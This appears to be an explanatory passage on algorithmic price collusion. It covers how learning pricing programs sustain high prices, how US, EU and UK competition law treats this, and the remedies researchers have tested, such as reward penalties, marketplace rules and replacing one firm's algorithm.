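Customers may be paying too much even when a negative result is correct. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) show that two pricing strategies can form an equilibrium with near-monopoly prices although neither contains an explicit threat. They suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include such cases.

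A firm can keep prices up without responding to its rival. In a simple example, two firms, A and B, sell the same product, which costs them nothing to make. Prices are whole numbers, and customers pay up to 10. In each round, B ignores A and charges 10 or 5 with equal probability. A uses a program that learns which price earns the most on average. If A charges 4, it wins every customer and earns 4 per customer. If it charges 9, it wins only when B charges 10, but earns 4.5 on average. A therefore learns to charge 9, and customers pay 7 on average, although the competitive price is close to zero.

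If an auditor forces A to charge 4 for a round, B does not respond, because it does not use A's prices as an input. A's average profit falls from 4.5 to 4, so the deviation is unprofitable even without punishment. B could earn more for a while by always charging 8, but A would then learn to charge 7. B's random low prices keep A's price high by making moderate undercutting unprofitable. A one-round test on frozen programs would correctly find no reward or punishment by either program, yet customers would still pay far more than in a competitive market.

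### What the law prohibits

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Harrington explains that courts look for a "meeting of minds" and, in practice, for an overt act of communication. Two managers who independently buy learning programs, with no idea that the programs will collude, have neither communicated nor reached a meeting of minds. Harrington therefore concludes that collusion by such programs is lawful, even if it includes punishment.

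He proposes prohibiting pricing algorithms that have certain properties, whether or not the firms agreed on anything. Researchers would first let many learning programs compete in simulated markets, then look for properties that appear with high prices but not with competitive ones, and then rerun the markets with those properties banned. He does not suggest a general ban on using rivals' past prices, which can help a firm estimate demand. He cites Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition", as a legal basis. Calvano and colleagues suggested in 2020 that agencies and courts could subpoena suspect algorithms and test them in a close replica of the industry. A forced-deviation test would then supply evidence of a prohibited property.

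Recent American measures take a different approach. *Algorithmic Pricing, Antitrust Risk, and the Role of Economic Analysis* (2026), from the economic consultancy Secretariat, cites federal settlements with Agri Stats and with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, as well as new laws in California and New York. California's law covers pricing algorithms that two or more firms use, and New York's covers software that coordinates rents. Neither law easily covers two programs that learn separately to punish each other's price cuts. Sethi's *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (2026) argues that existing antitrust law can still be applied to them, because the usual reasons for tolerating tacit collusion between people do not apply to algorithms.

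Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, warn against laws that try to stop all implicit exchange of information between algorithms. They prove that, in some games, a broad class of learning programs cannot fully use the information in past play without also generating valuable new information. A complete ban could therefore prohibit programs that learn to compete. The proof uses games constructed for the purpose, and the paper cites pricing games in which learning leads to a Nash equilibrium, so this problem need not arise in every market.

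Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and "concerted practices" between firms. Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, argues that this leaves a gap when self-learning algorithms coordinate prices without human input. The same question arises under the United Kingdom's Competition Act 1998, which uses the same basic categories. The British regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, can also investigate a whole market and impose remedies without proving that any firm broke the law. High prices would be relevant to such an investigation even if no threat of punishment sustained them.

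### Remedies for enforced and unenforced prices

If punishment holds prices up, a remedy can target the response to a cut. Sivachandran and Paleja do this during training by subtracting a penalty from a program's reward:

reward = profit − λ × distance

The distance measures how differently the program behaves after cooperation and after defection, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With a large enough λ, two programs that settle on a credible scheme will provably settle on one without punishment. The method, CURB, also adds invented experiences in which a program undercuts its rivals and nobody retaliates. In 20 runs of the 15-price duopoly, the profit index averaged 0.88 without CURB and 0.002 with it at λ = 0.5.

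The proof does not explain this success. Profits are in units of the monopoly profit, and by the demand formula the proof would need λ to be at least about 1, but 0.2 was enough in the experiments. At λ = 0.2, the penalty alone lowered profits only part of the way to the Nash level, and the invented experiences alone had little effect. Together they brought profits close to that level. Sivachandran and Paleja also forced a price cut on programs trained with only the penalty, at λ = 0.5, and the rival no longer responded. Removing punishment therefore does not guarantee competitive prices, since two programs that have stopped responding to each other may keep charging a high price until one discovers that a cut would raise its profit.

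A marketplace can weaken punishment without access to the sellers' pricing programs. Assad and colleagues describe experiments with a rule that shows customers only the cheapest products and gives a seller that cuts its price an advantage in later rounds, even if rivals then undercut it slightly. Retaliation takes fewer customers from that seller, so cutting prices becomes more attractive. Prices fell substantially among Q-learners, and customers gained overall despite having fewer products to choose from. A simpler rule without the lasting advantage had mixed results when the programs weighted future profit heavily.

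If high prices persist only because programs have not learned to compete, banning them from responding to rivals' prices achieves little. Courthoud's self-punishing programs charged high prices without ever observing their rivals' prices. The natural remedy is better learning, for example by having each program calculate what it would have earned at other prices. More exploration can also correct mistakes, but it may help programs that can punish learn to do so, as it did in den Boer and colleagues' two-price game.

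Another option is to replace one firm's program. If the rivals merely fail to compete, the new program can profitably undercut them, and prices should fall as the rivals adapt. If the rivals punish price cuts effectively, the new program may learn to keep its price high. Separating programs that were trained together would probably lower prices at first, but the benefit might not last, because programs that keep learning soon regain most of their profits with a new partner.

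The replacement could also follow a rule that does not respond to threats. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies markets where the cheapest seller wins every customer and the sellers start in equilibrium. One seller then switches to a no-regret rule, which over time earns almost as much as the best single price would have earned against the prices its rivals actually charged. If that seller was earning no more than the median profit, the average market price falls to at most (ln N + 1)/N of the highest possible price, where N is the number of sellers. This limit is 33 per cent with ten sellers but 85 per cent with two. The result assumes that the other sellers keep their strategies. If they can adapt to the switch, prices may stay high however many sellers there are.

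A penalty on high prices applies whatever their cause, so an authority using one would not need to prove that agents punish deviations. Garra tested such a penalty on language-model agents, with a simulated regulator that charged firms according to the expected damage from prices above the Nash level. The penalty took its largest share of profit while prices stayed high, and shrank as they fell back. The authority would, however, have to know the competitive price. If it underestimated the firms' costs, it would estimate that price too low and fine firms that were competing.
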